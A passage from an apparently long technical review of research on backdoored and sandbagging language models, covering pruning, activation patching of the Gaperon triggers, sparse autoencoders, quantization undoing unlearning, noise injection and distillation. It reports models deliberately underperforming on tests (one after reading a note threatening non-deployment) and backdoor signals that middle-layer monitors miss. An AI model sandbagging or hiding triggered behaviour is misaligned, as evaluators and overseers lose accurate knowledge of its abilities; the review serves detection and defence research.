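"With nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit's neurons fixed. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons, roughly 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, came close to both values.

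Arora and colleagues also found that the result depends on how neurons are ranked. One common method estimates a neuron's effect by averaging gradients over ten intermediate activity levels. It needed more neurons to reach the same faithfulness than a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. A behavior may therefore look more diffuse than it is because the neurons were ranked poorly, and poor ranking may also have contributed to the failures of pruning without the trigger.

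Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used ten million prompts to search for groups of neurons that are repeatedly important together, rather than choosing a behavior such as subject-verb agreement in advance. They found thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B. One group of six neurons makes the model continue with a vowel after "an". The researchers kept only these six, plus four neurons that are important on most kinds of text, out of 86,016 MLP neurons in the same layers, and the model's predictions were almost unchanged on most prompts ending in "an". Removing the six changed the predictions substantially, while removing six random neurons had very little effect.

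Groups of this kind don't explain most of what the model does. Such groups, with at most 128 neurons each, accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. Shilov and colleagues speculate that dedicating neurons to a function uses up capacity, which is worthwhile when the function is common and needs an exact answer. A backdoor that has to respond reliably to a fixed phrase also needs an exact answer, although the phrase is rare in ordinary text. In any case, ordinary functions can occupy as small a share of a model as a backdoor does, so an auditor can't infer from sparsity that a function is concealed.

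The "an" group also has backups, so a search that removes one neuron at a time would miss the whole group. Deleting any single member had almost no effect, even the strongest, which could produce most of the group's effect alone. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, deleting one particular neuron was enough to disrupt the prediction, so the same search would find that neuron.

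### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching leaves the network whole and changes what passes through it. In the Gaperon models, whose trigger makes them switch from English to French, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on an English prompt that ends with the trigger, and store the activity of every component.
2. Run it again with the trigger destroyed, for instance by replacing the trigger's tokens with random noise, so that the model continues in English.
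3. Repeat the second run, but give one component its stored activity from the first.

If the model now leans toward French, that component carries information about the trigger. To measure this, Kulumba and colleagues take the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens as its next word and subtract the average for a set of English tokens. Call the difference L. Recovery then has the same form as retention:

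recovery = (L patched − L destroyed) / (L triggered − L destroyed)

In their experiments, L was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the trigger destroyed. A component that brings L back to 3.1 therefore scores (3.1 + 0.9)/(5.5 + 0.9), or about 62%. The experimenter can also do the reverse, putting a component's activity from the damaged run into the triggered run, to test whether the switch depends on that component. The two tests can give different results for the same component, as the "an" neurons show.

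The method used to destroy the trigger affects the result. In six of the ten cases that Kulumba and colleagues read, random noise made the model produce repeated characters, bits of code or other broken text instead of English. When they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger, most figures agreed to within about three percentage points. However, restoring the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the switch with noise and 47% with words, because noise had damaged the other trigger positions so badly that later heads could get no usable information from them.

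### Heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues used patching to test whether the trigger relies on attention heads that the model uses for language anyway. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which have a second trigger that switches them to German.

To find trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing invented Latin phrases of the same length. They patched each head with its average output on the real trigger and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the target language. To find language heads, they did the same without a trigger, comparing passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English. They then took the ten strongest heads of each kind and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number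 in at least one.

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so 3 to 6 of the top ten heads appeared on both lists. For random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Lasnier and colleagues also checked that training on the triggers had not created these language heads, and found that Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, relied on many of the same heads.

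In each model, they also compared what the most important shared head wrote into the residual stream after a trigger with what it wrote after ordinary text in the same language. The two outputs pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), except for French in the smallest model, where the similarity was 0.13.

Random lists are a lenient baseline because both experiments end with the model producing the same French or German word, so any head that helps produce that word can appear on both lists. A stricter baseline would use heads that matter for some unrelated change in the output. The Jaccard index also ignores how strong each head's effect is, so it doesn't measure how much of the switch passes through the shared heads.

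Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, whether it followed the trigger or ordinary German. It hardly affected how well the two larger models predicted French in either case. Lasnier and colleagues think the models have redundant pathways for French because they saw so much of it in training. If so, the French trigger would still work after pruning those heads for the same reason that ordinary French prediction would.

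### From the trigger to the last layer

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Recognition happens mostly in layers 3 to 7 of 32, where attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head serves as the detector, since none they tested recovered more than about 3% of the switch alone, and the ten strongest together recovered only 20% to 25%.

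Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens cut the share of prompts leaning toward French from 98% to 12%. Shuffling its three words while keeping each word intact made little difference, except when the order was completely reversed, and even then the trigger worked 70% of the time. The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then add the words together. All six word orders are therefore triggers in effect, although the developers planted only one.

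The signal is hard to see between detection and output. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French from English text using the residual stream. At most of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labeled triggered prompts as English, and the label changed to French only near the end. Yet damaging the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been present at every layer. A defender monitoring the middle layers for signs of French would have missed it.

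The paper's own measurements give reason to doubt its description of this hidden signal as orthogonal to ordinary French, meaning that it lies in an unrelated direction of the residual stream. The researchers estimated the direction for French by averaging the difference between French and English versions of the same sentences. This average is stable only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the difference points in different directions for different sentence pairs, so there is no well-defined French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The experiments do show that classifiers trained on ordinary French miss a signal that the switch needs.

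Patching the last layer's MLP, which turns the signal into French words, recovered about 62% of the switch. An attention layer halfway through the model came second at 22%, but its effect varied greatly between prompts, and the researchers couldn't work out what it does.

Ordinary French also passes through this MLP, but the layer contains thousands of neurons, and patching all of them at once can't show whether triggered and ordinary French use the same ones. Kulumba and colleagues also didn't measure how much blocking the trigger degrades ordinary French. They observed that damaging the last position can make the output incoherent, which isn't surprising, since that position holds everything the model has computed about its next word.

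### Separating the signal from everything around it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for a smaller target inside that crowded position, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

activity ≈ constant + h_1 × d_1 + h_2 × d_2 + …

Each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each h is its strength, which is zero for most features on most inputs. The experimenter can remove one feature by setting its h to zero, which leaves the rest of the activity unchanged even if no neurons are dedicated to that feature.

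They first ranked features by how reliably they respond to triggered prompts and not to translation requests or samples of ordinary training text. Then they tested whether removing the top-ranked features stops the switch, and whether adding one to an ordinary English prompt causes it. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger perfectly, but removing them hardly changed how often the model switched to French. Features in the residual stream detected it almost as well, and removing up to ten of them cut triggered French from 82% of prompts to 3% and triggered German from 92% to zero. One feature accounted for most of the drop in each case.

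In the last layer, by contrast, the features that best distinguished triggered prompts mostly promoted common French words, and they often responded to ordinary French too. When they were removed, triggered French rose from 71% to 77%. By this layer, the trigger's effect had apparently merged into the model's normal way of writing French.

The layer-15 features come closer than anything else in Gaperon to a separable backdoor. After removing them, Antoun and colleagues scored the language of the text but not the model's general ability, so how much of that ability remains is unknown. Most of it probably does, because the best feature is almost never active on ordinary text and setting it to zero would usually change nothing. The autoencoder itself does some damage because it reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly.

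It isn't clear exactly what the feature detects. In the autoencoder that gave these results, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, so it can't by itself determine which language the model uses. The model may have learned a general signal that a trigger has appeared, or the feature may respond to any odd Latin phrase. The comparison texts contained no invented Latin of the kind that Lasnier and colleagues used, so these results can't show which explanation is right.

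An auditor who didn't know the trigger would also struggle to find the feature. These autoencoders were trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained triggers. When the share was 0.02%, as in a normal sample of the training data, the best removal at that layer reduced triggered French by only 38 points. Autoencoders trained without triggers still learned features that can turn English into French, but at layer 15 their reconstruction lost most of the trigger's effect before the researchers removed anything.

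### Combining a small detector with a shared output

The mask experiments stop a backdoor by removing a tiny part of the model, while the patching experiments find the trigger working through heads and layers that ordinary language needs. A small trigger detector that feeds into these shared components explains both results. Breaking any one step in that path stops the backdoor, so a search for the least damaging removal will find the step that ordinary behavior needs least. Patching measures every component that carries the effect, including the final ones, which the model would use for any French sentence.

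Gaperon's second trigger, which makes the model write in German, supports the idea of a borrowed output, meaning that the trigger's signal can only use an ability the model already has. German made up less than 1% of the model's training text. Removing the right features stopped triggered German completely. In the same set of autoencoders, adding a single feature to ordinary prompts produced French on up to 89% of them but never produced German. The real trigger does produce German, however, so its signal must include more than one feature.

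Whether the detector is small depends on the unit of measurement. Gaperon's detector is spread over more than ten attention heads in several layers, but one feature, a direction at layer 15, accounts for most of its effect. An experimenter pruning whole heads would miss that feature. It is also unknown whether the detecting heads serve other functions. They had no measurable effect when the trigger's tokens were shuffled, but that shows only that they distinguish the trigger from a shuffled copy.

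DeCNIP fits this account less well, because its neurons respond to strings that look nothing like the trigger and are also essential to the model's ordinary work. It seems to have weakened a shared component just enough to stop the backdoor. That result is still compatible with a detector that feeds shared components, but in that case stopping the backdoor isn't evidence that anyone has found the detector.

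To distinguish the two kinds of target, an experimenter could plant two unrelated triggers for the same behavior, find the critical neurons using only the first, and remove them. If the second trigger still works, the neurons were part of the first trigger's detector. If both fail, the neurons belong to a later stage that both triggers use. The substitute strings in DeCNIP come close to this test and suggest that its neurons belong to the shared stage. The question is open for the neurons that *SafeSeek* removed.

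### Planting a backdoor early or late

The mask and patching experiments also used backdoors that were inserted in different ways. Gaperon's developers mixed its triggers into the pretraining text. *SafeSeek* added its backdoors to finished models by training a small correction to the weights while leaving the original weights fixed. Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on attacks that also start from finished models, and some of these attacks edit the weights directly without further training.

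A backdoor added late, through fine-tuning, is likely to reuse abilities the model already has, such as refusing, complying or classifying. A brief round of fine-tuning only has to connect a trigger to one of them. That would produce a small removable link and a large shared remainder, much as the mask results suggest. In pretraining, the trigger and the ability develop together over a much longer time. The model could develop parts dedicated to the trigger, or the trigger could become so integrated into its general language processing that no separable link remains.

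Gaperon seems to fit neither pattern completely. Its output stage is at least partly shared, as a late backdoor's would be, but a single direction carries most of the signal halfway through the network. Model size may also matter. Antoun and colleagues found features that responded to both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model, but none in the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model, unlike the smaller one, appears to have developed a common component for triggers.

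Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors added by fine-tuning may work quite differently from the one they traced. The existing results can't settle this, because the early and late backdoors also differ in the behavior they cause, the models they are in and the method used to study them. To settle it, researchers would have to plant the same trigger and behavior in the same model at both stages, then apply both masks and patching to each version.

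## Quantization and random noise in the weights

Quantization and random noise change nearly every weight, so an experimenter can use them without knowing what triggers a hidden behavior or guessing which weights produce it. They first destroy whatever depends on small or precise adjustments to the weights, which may be the hidden behavior or the effect of the training that was supposed to suppress it.

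### How far rounding moves a weight

A quantizer usually handles the weights in groups. With N bits per weight, a common rule sets a step size s for the group and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of it:

s = max|W| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

Here max|W| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. If it is 0.8, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose further training lowers one weight from 0.37 to 0.36. At 4 bits both values round to 0.4, so the change disappears. At 8 bits 0.37 rounds to 0.36875 and 0.36 rounds to 0.3625, so the two models still differ.

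A change smaller than the step can survive quantization if the weight is near a rounding boundary. For example, lowering a weight from 0.355 to 0.345 moves its 4-bit value from 0.4 to 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 0.01 crosses a boundary for about one weight in ten at 4 bits. At 8 bits, it crosses at least one boundary for every weight.

### Knowledge that comes back after unlearning

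Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text, from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantizing an unlearned model can bring the knowledge back. The experiments used language models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels.

They used two methods of forgetting. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes that text less likely, but its updates shrink once the text is much less likely than it was in the original model. Both methods can ruin a model, so the researchers combined each with one of two safeguards. The first continues ordinary training on text that the model should keep. The second penalizes the model when its predictions on that text differ from the original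 model's.

To test memory, they gave each model the start of a passage and scored its continuation out of 100 for how closely it matched the real one. The table shows the scores for the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
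| Gradient ascent, penalty for differing | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, penalty for differing | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed very little. At 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models could again reproduce much of the text. The retrained model's score is the floor for measuring retention. At full precision, gradient ascent with the penalty falls below that floor, so the model seems to retain nothing. At 4 bits, it retains (75.6 − 13.6)/(85.3 − 13.6), or 86%, as much as the quantized original. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding error gave nearly the same results on the news articles.

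Zhang and colleagues report that unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits, averaged over the methods with safeguards. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give lower figures for the news articles, about 13% and 54%. These figures rest on the 2024 measurements, since the scores they list for standard unlearning match the 2024 ones to the decimal. Averaging the recitation scores of the four methods with safeguards and dividing by the unquantized original model's score gives both figures. But quantization also lowers the original model's score, from 58.4 to 34.2. The quantized unlearned models reach about 92% of that lower score, so the unlearning has almost no effect left.

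### Why the knowledge comes back

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight updates. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model, while Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at rates of up to 0.0003. The weights therefore stay close to their original values during unlearning, and most of them round to the same 4-bit values as before.

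Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how the error changes around the unlearned model. If L is the error on the unlearning objective, W the weights and ΔW the change that rounding makes to them, then

L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + g · ΔW + ½ ΔWᵀ H ΔW

where g is the slope of L at W and H its curvature. They plotted the error in two random directions and found that it curves much more steeply for the text to be forgotten than for the text to be kept. On this account, forgetting works only in a narrow range of weights, and rounding pushes the model out of it.

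Quantization also repaired damage that unlearning had done to knowledge the model was meant to keep. A narrow range explains why forgetting fails, but it doesn't explain this recovery. On the news articles, gradient ascent with the penalty lowered the model's score on that knowledge from 55.2 to 23.1. After 4-bit quantization, the score rose to 45.8, close to the quantized original model's 48.2. This would be expected if most weights had returned to their old rounded values.

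Rounding can still preserve the total of many small changes, even though it erases most of them individually. If 1,000 weights are spread evenly between allowed values that are 0.1 apart, and unlearning raises each weight by 0.01, about 900 will round to the same value as before and about 100 will round to a value 0.1 higher. The total change is about 10 with or without rounding. Rounding might nevertheless undo the unlearning because the unlearning depends on many precise adjustments, which rounding replaces with fewer, larger ones. Another possible reason is that the weights are spread unevenly. One large weight sets the step for its whole group, so if most of the others are close to zero, hardly any will be near a rounding boundary. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by counting how many weights round to different values in the original and unlearned models.

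### Unlearning that survives 4 bits

Other researchers have since repeated the test with their own unlearned models, and the knowledge doesn't always return. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared several methods on the same news articles and novels. The table gives recitation scores at full precision and at 4 bits.

| Method | News | Novels |
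|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 → 46.4 | 99.7 → 94.0 |
| NPO, penalty for differing | 6.3 → 39.4 | 0.0 → 49.2 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 → 37.6 | 0.0 → 71.3 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 0.3 → 7.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| RMU | 27.2 → 21.8 | 11.1 → 8.4 |
| MASC | 1.1 → 5.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't refer back to the original model. Both methods fail badly here, which confirms the 2024 finding. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic, and its scores fall slightly at 4 bits, as the original model's do. MASC, Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method, makes each word of the unwanted text less likely until a few plausible alternatives can compete with it, then stops. However, recitation scores can miss knowledge that returns at 4 bits. On questions about the novels, the gradient ascent model scored 0 at full precision and 29 at 4 bits, although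 it still couldn't recite them.

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only one weight matrix in the MLP of each of four neighboring layers, and pushed the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic away from its original state. Their model scored 0.05 on reciting the novels at full precision and 1.6 at 4 bits. They also removed hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B, a language model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these topics fell from 51.6% to 28.0%, and was 27.5% after 4-bit quantization. Guessing would give 25%.

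The methods that resist quantization tend to train fewer parameters. RMU and KUDA train only a few layers. MASC trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to them. With fewer trained parameters, each probably has to change more to produce the same effect, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding. This is an inference from how the methods work. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of update size, because they also differ in what they train the model to do.

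Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by raising the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updating only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with the penalty, this cut the 4-bit recitation score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the score of a model that had never seen them. But larger updates can do more damage. With the other safeguard, the same change reduced the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2 and its score on trivia questions from 6.7 to zero.

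Wang and colleagues instead round weights during unlearning, so training has to reach a solution that works with rounded values. They round the weights that matter much more for forgetting than for keeping other knowledge, and update only the layers most relevant to forgetting. On the news articles, this lowered the 4-bit recitation score of the gradient ascent model with the penalty from 33.8 to 22.2, compared with 18.5 for a quantized model retrained without the articles. The score on knowledge to be kept also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9.

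Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, recommend LoRA because it tolerates higher learning rates. They merge the LoRA correction into the weights before quantizing, which makes the test fair, since a correction stored separately could escape the rounding. But their results don't show that LoRA prevents quantization from restoring the unwanted text, because the models unlearned without LoRA recovered hardly any of it. Those models' recitation and question-answering scores for that text never rose by more than 1.4 points at 4 bits. In some cases, unlearning had removed little. For instance, gradient ascent with training on kept text had lowered the recitation score for the news articles only from 56.9 to 52.2. In other cases, the text stayed forgotten after quantization. LoRA's clearest benefit was helping several models keep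 more of their other knowledge at 4 bits.

Standard unlearning often fails when the model is quantized to 4 bits, but the outcome depends on the training settings as well as the method. Distilling the unlearned model into a new network is another possible remedy, since a new network has no old weights for quantization to restore.

### Small updates and spare capacity

In these experiments, quantization undoes the training that hides the unwanted knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself in place. Rounding may undo small updates whatever their purpose, so it could remove a backdoor that an attacker added to a finished model with such updates, or bring back a harmful behavior that a developer used them to train out.

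Quantization therefore mainly tests how large and robust an update is, and is weak evidence of whether a behavior uses spare capacity. A backdoor with its own neurons and large weights should survive rounding, although pruning could remove it cleanly. Such backdoors may be common, since Li, Jiang and Yi found that backdoor filters in image networks often have unusually large weights. A backdoor made of slight adjustments to neurons the model already uses would be more vulnerable to rounding, even though it shares all its neurons with ordinary behavior. Treating survival under quantization as a sign of shared neurons would misclassify both backdoors.

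Memorized text gives a rough idea of how an ordinary planted backdoor might fare under quantization, because in both cases a particular opening produces a fixed continuation. If the retrained models' scores are counted as zero, then by Di Gennaro and colleagues' figures, 4-bit quantization preserved 94% of the original model's recitation of the novels and 71% of its recitation of the news. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, it preserved 84% and 42%. At 8 bits, Zhang and colleagues' original model recited the novels almost perfectly. A backdoor trained in as thoroughly would probably survive at 8 bits, and much of it would probably survive at 4. But a backdoor usually has to produce one kind of response to many different inputs, which is a different task from reciting a passage.

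*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that some backdoors are built to appear only after quantization. A model that behaves well at full precision may therefore misbehave once someone quantizes it.

An experimenter could separate the effect of an update's size from the effect of its location by planting the same backdoor several times at different learning rates. If the backdoors occupy similar neurons but only those from small updates disappear at 4 bits, then the size of the update determines whether a backdoor survives quantization.

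### Noise in models that underperform on purpose

Rounding error behaves somewhat like random noise. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, the error has a standard deviation of s/√12, where s is the step size, or about 0.29 of a step. An experimenter can draw new noise repeatedly to test hundreds of slightly damaged copies of one model, whereas rounding gives the same result every time.

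Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Noise should lower an honest model's score or leave it about the same. If a model is sandbagging, noise might disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the ability, and the score would rise.

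They added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the weights, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent. They repeated the sweep with five sets of random numbers and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The experiments covered three kinds of sandbagging. In the first, a prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. In the second, the models were password-locked: fine-tuning had taught them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the third, the prompt asked for the model's best performance, but a file it read during the task contained a developer's note saying that the model would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic.

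| Setting | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio when honest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, five small models | 1.18 to 10.3 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Prompted, Llama-3.1-70B | 1.56 to 2.74 | 1.00 to 1.05 |
| Password-locked, DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Password-locked, Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 3.1 | 1.01 |
| Developer's note, Mistral Large, school mathematics | 1.5 | 1.08 |

For the password-locked models, "honest" means that the prompt contained the password. For Mistral Large, it means that the note said the model would not be deployed if it did badly.

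Noise raised the scores of sandbagging models more than those of honest ones in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. For example, when Llama-3-8B was instructed to fail a test of hazardous knowledge, its ratio was 1.18, compared with 1.07 when it was not sandbagging. A simple classifier given only the ratios identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy in models it had not been trained on. Mistral Large solved 67% of 30 mathematics problems after reading the developer's note, and two of its noisy copies solved all 30. Without noise, the model often wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardize its deployment, but the two copies with perfect scores never mentioned the incentive.

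### How much of the gain is recovered ability

The improvement ratio can rise without any hidden ability coming back. A model told to answer incorrectly can score below chance, and noise that leaves it guessing at random will raise its score. The largest ratio, 10.3, came from Phi-3-medium on school science questions. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model must have started below 10%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, which would have produced a ratio of at least 2.5, more than most of the ratios in the prompted experiments.

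The mathematics results are more convincing, because those problems have no list of answers to guess from. Noise increased the prompted models' scores by about 80%. It increased the password-locked DeepSeek model's score fivefold, although that figure has a large standard error of 1.7.

The honest models are also an imperfect comparison, because a model that already scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, however much noise helps it. A better control would be a model that really is weak, such as one trained to imitate the same poor answers without ever having had the ability. If noise improved the locked model and not the weak one, the difference would have to come from the hidden ability.

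The experiments also provide little evidence of where in a network the sandbagging happens. In the prompted cases, the same weights produce good or bad answers depending on the prompt, so the weights don't store sandbagging as a separate behavior that noise could have removed. The noise probably disrupted the model's ability to follow an awkward instruction before it disrupted its ability to answer the question. Mistral Large may similarly have stopped taking the developer's note into account. Quantization doesn't necessarily have this effect, since the version of Llama-3.1-70B in these experiments was already quantized and still followed the instruction to fail.

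The password-locked models are closer to a planted backdoor, because training put the underperformance into their weights. They also resemble the unlearned models, in which later training suppressed an ability that the network kept. Noise doesn't return weights to their earlier values as rounding can, so here the suppression must have been more fragile than the ability. It might be fragile because it depends on small weight updates, uses only a few parts of the network, or needs several steps to work in sequence. The improvement ratio is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

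Tice and colleagues expect the method to work less well on harder tasks, such as software engineering, because noise may destroy a delicate ability as quickly as whatever is suppressing it. They also caution that Mistral Large was their only case of a model underperforming without instructions or special training, and that sandbagging that develops during a model's main training might respond differently. Such sandbagging could be as deeply trained as the ability it conceals, and there would then be no reason to expect noise to disrupt it first.

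## Distillation into a new network

Pruning, quantization and noise change a network that already contains the hidden behavior. Distillation trains a new network, which can acquire the behavior only through the teacher's outputs.

The standard method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, makes the probabilities more even:

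p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a sign classifier gives a photograph a score of 6 for a stop sign, 2 for a speed-limit sign and 0 for a warning sign. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%, so the student gets a stronger signal about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. The student learns from a collection of inputs, the transfer set, by minimizing

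loss = (1 − λ) × E(right answer, student at T = 1) + λ × T² × E(teacher at T, student at T)

E is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the target, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the second term's gradients by about that much. With λ = 1, the transfer set needs no labels.

A student language model can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. Developers often use a simpler version, in which the teacher writes text and the student trains on it without seeing those probabilities.

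Both versions add up the error over the transfer set only. If a backdoored teacher and a clean one gave exactly the same probabilities for every plain sign, a student shown only plain signs would get the same training from either. Real teachers never match that closely, and small differences in probability can carry information about things missing from the transfer set. *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”* reproduces an experiment by Hinton and colleagues in which the student never sees a 3 during training and is then tested on 3s. The student can learn about 3s because the teacher gives some images of other digits a higher probability of being a 3 than it gives the rest.

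### Students of the same size as the teacher

Quantization can restore unlearned knowledge, and so can further training on the unwanted material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the speed of this relearning to test whether an ability was gone or only suppressed.

The researchers trained small models from scratch so that they could control what each one learned. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and aimed to remove its Korean. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on arithmetic, and aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each model, they also trained an "oracle" with the same architecture on data that excluded the unwanted material.

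The first experiment imitated perfect unlearning. Two students were trained to match the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text. One started from the weights of the model that knew Korean, the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the oracle. Lee and colleagues then trained each student on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and recorded the best recovery at each point in training. The student that started from the old weights regained Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. The results were the same when the experiment used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

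The first student behaved like a model that had never learned Korean, even on Korean text, but the language was still easy to recover from its weights. Half of the transfer set was Korean, so a gap in the data can't explain this. Once a student's outputs match the teacher's, the loss does little to change its weights further, whatever they still contain.

Relearning speed is hard to interpret without comparing it to the oracle's. A network that has learned English will probably learn Korean faster than an untrained one, so fast learning alone isn't evidence of a suppressed ability.

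Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every token an equal probability on unwanted text. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to about 80%. Distilling the unlearned models into randomly initialized students slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods, in some cases almost to the speed of a model that had never seen the material. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, so its outputs were worse training targets for the student.

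All these students had the same architecture as their teachers, and a network of that size had already learned both abilities, so a shortage of capacity can't explain why the students lost the unwanted one. The teacher's outputs simply didn't teach them Korean. If a smaller student fails to inherit a hidden behavior, the reason may also be that the teacher's outputs didn't teach it, and an experimenter needs a student of the teacher's size to rule that out.

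### Damaging the old weights first

Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged copy:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

N is a set of random numbers like those used to initialize a new network. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and at α = β = 1 N replaces them completely. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 for their main comparison with other methods. If a weight is 0.50 and its random number is 0.20, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage therefore comes from shrinking the weights, and shrinking them without adding noise could also work.

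The repair continued until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted abilities or had gone through the pretraining data once. To measure how much this helped, Lee and colleagues calculated

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is performance on the unwanted ability after relearning, and "filtered" means a model trained without the unwanted data. A score of 0 means that the ability returns as easily as after unlearning alone, and 1 means that it returns as slowly as in a model that never had it.

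More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only at about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It still took far more computation than the unlearning itself, which took 10 to 500 training steps.

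The method worked less well when Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

UNDO damages every weight in the same way, so it can't show where the suppressed ability is stored. The wanted abilities recover because distillation retrains them. Distillation doesn't retrain an ability that the teacher no longer displays, whether that ability had its own neurons or shared them.

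### Backdoors that students learn from the data

If the transfer set contains triggered inputs, a student may learn the backdoor mostly from those examples rather than from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, distinguished these two sources by training some students without a teacher.

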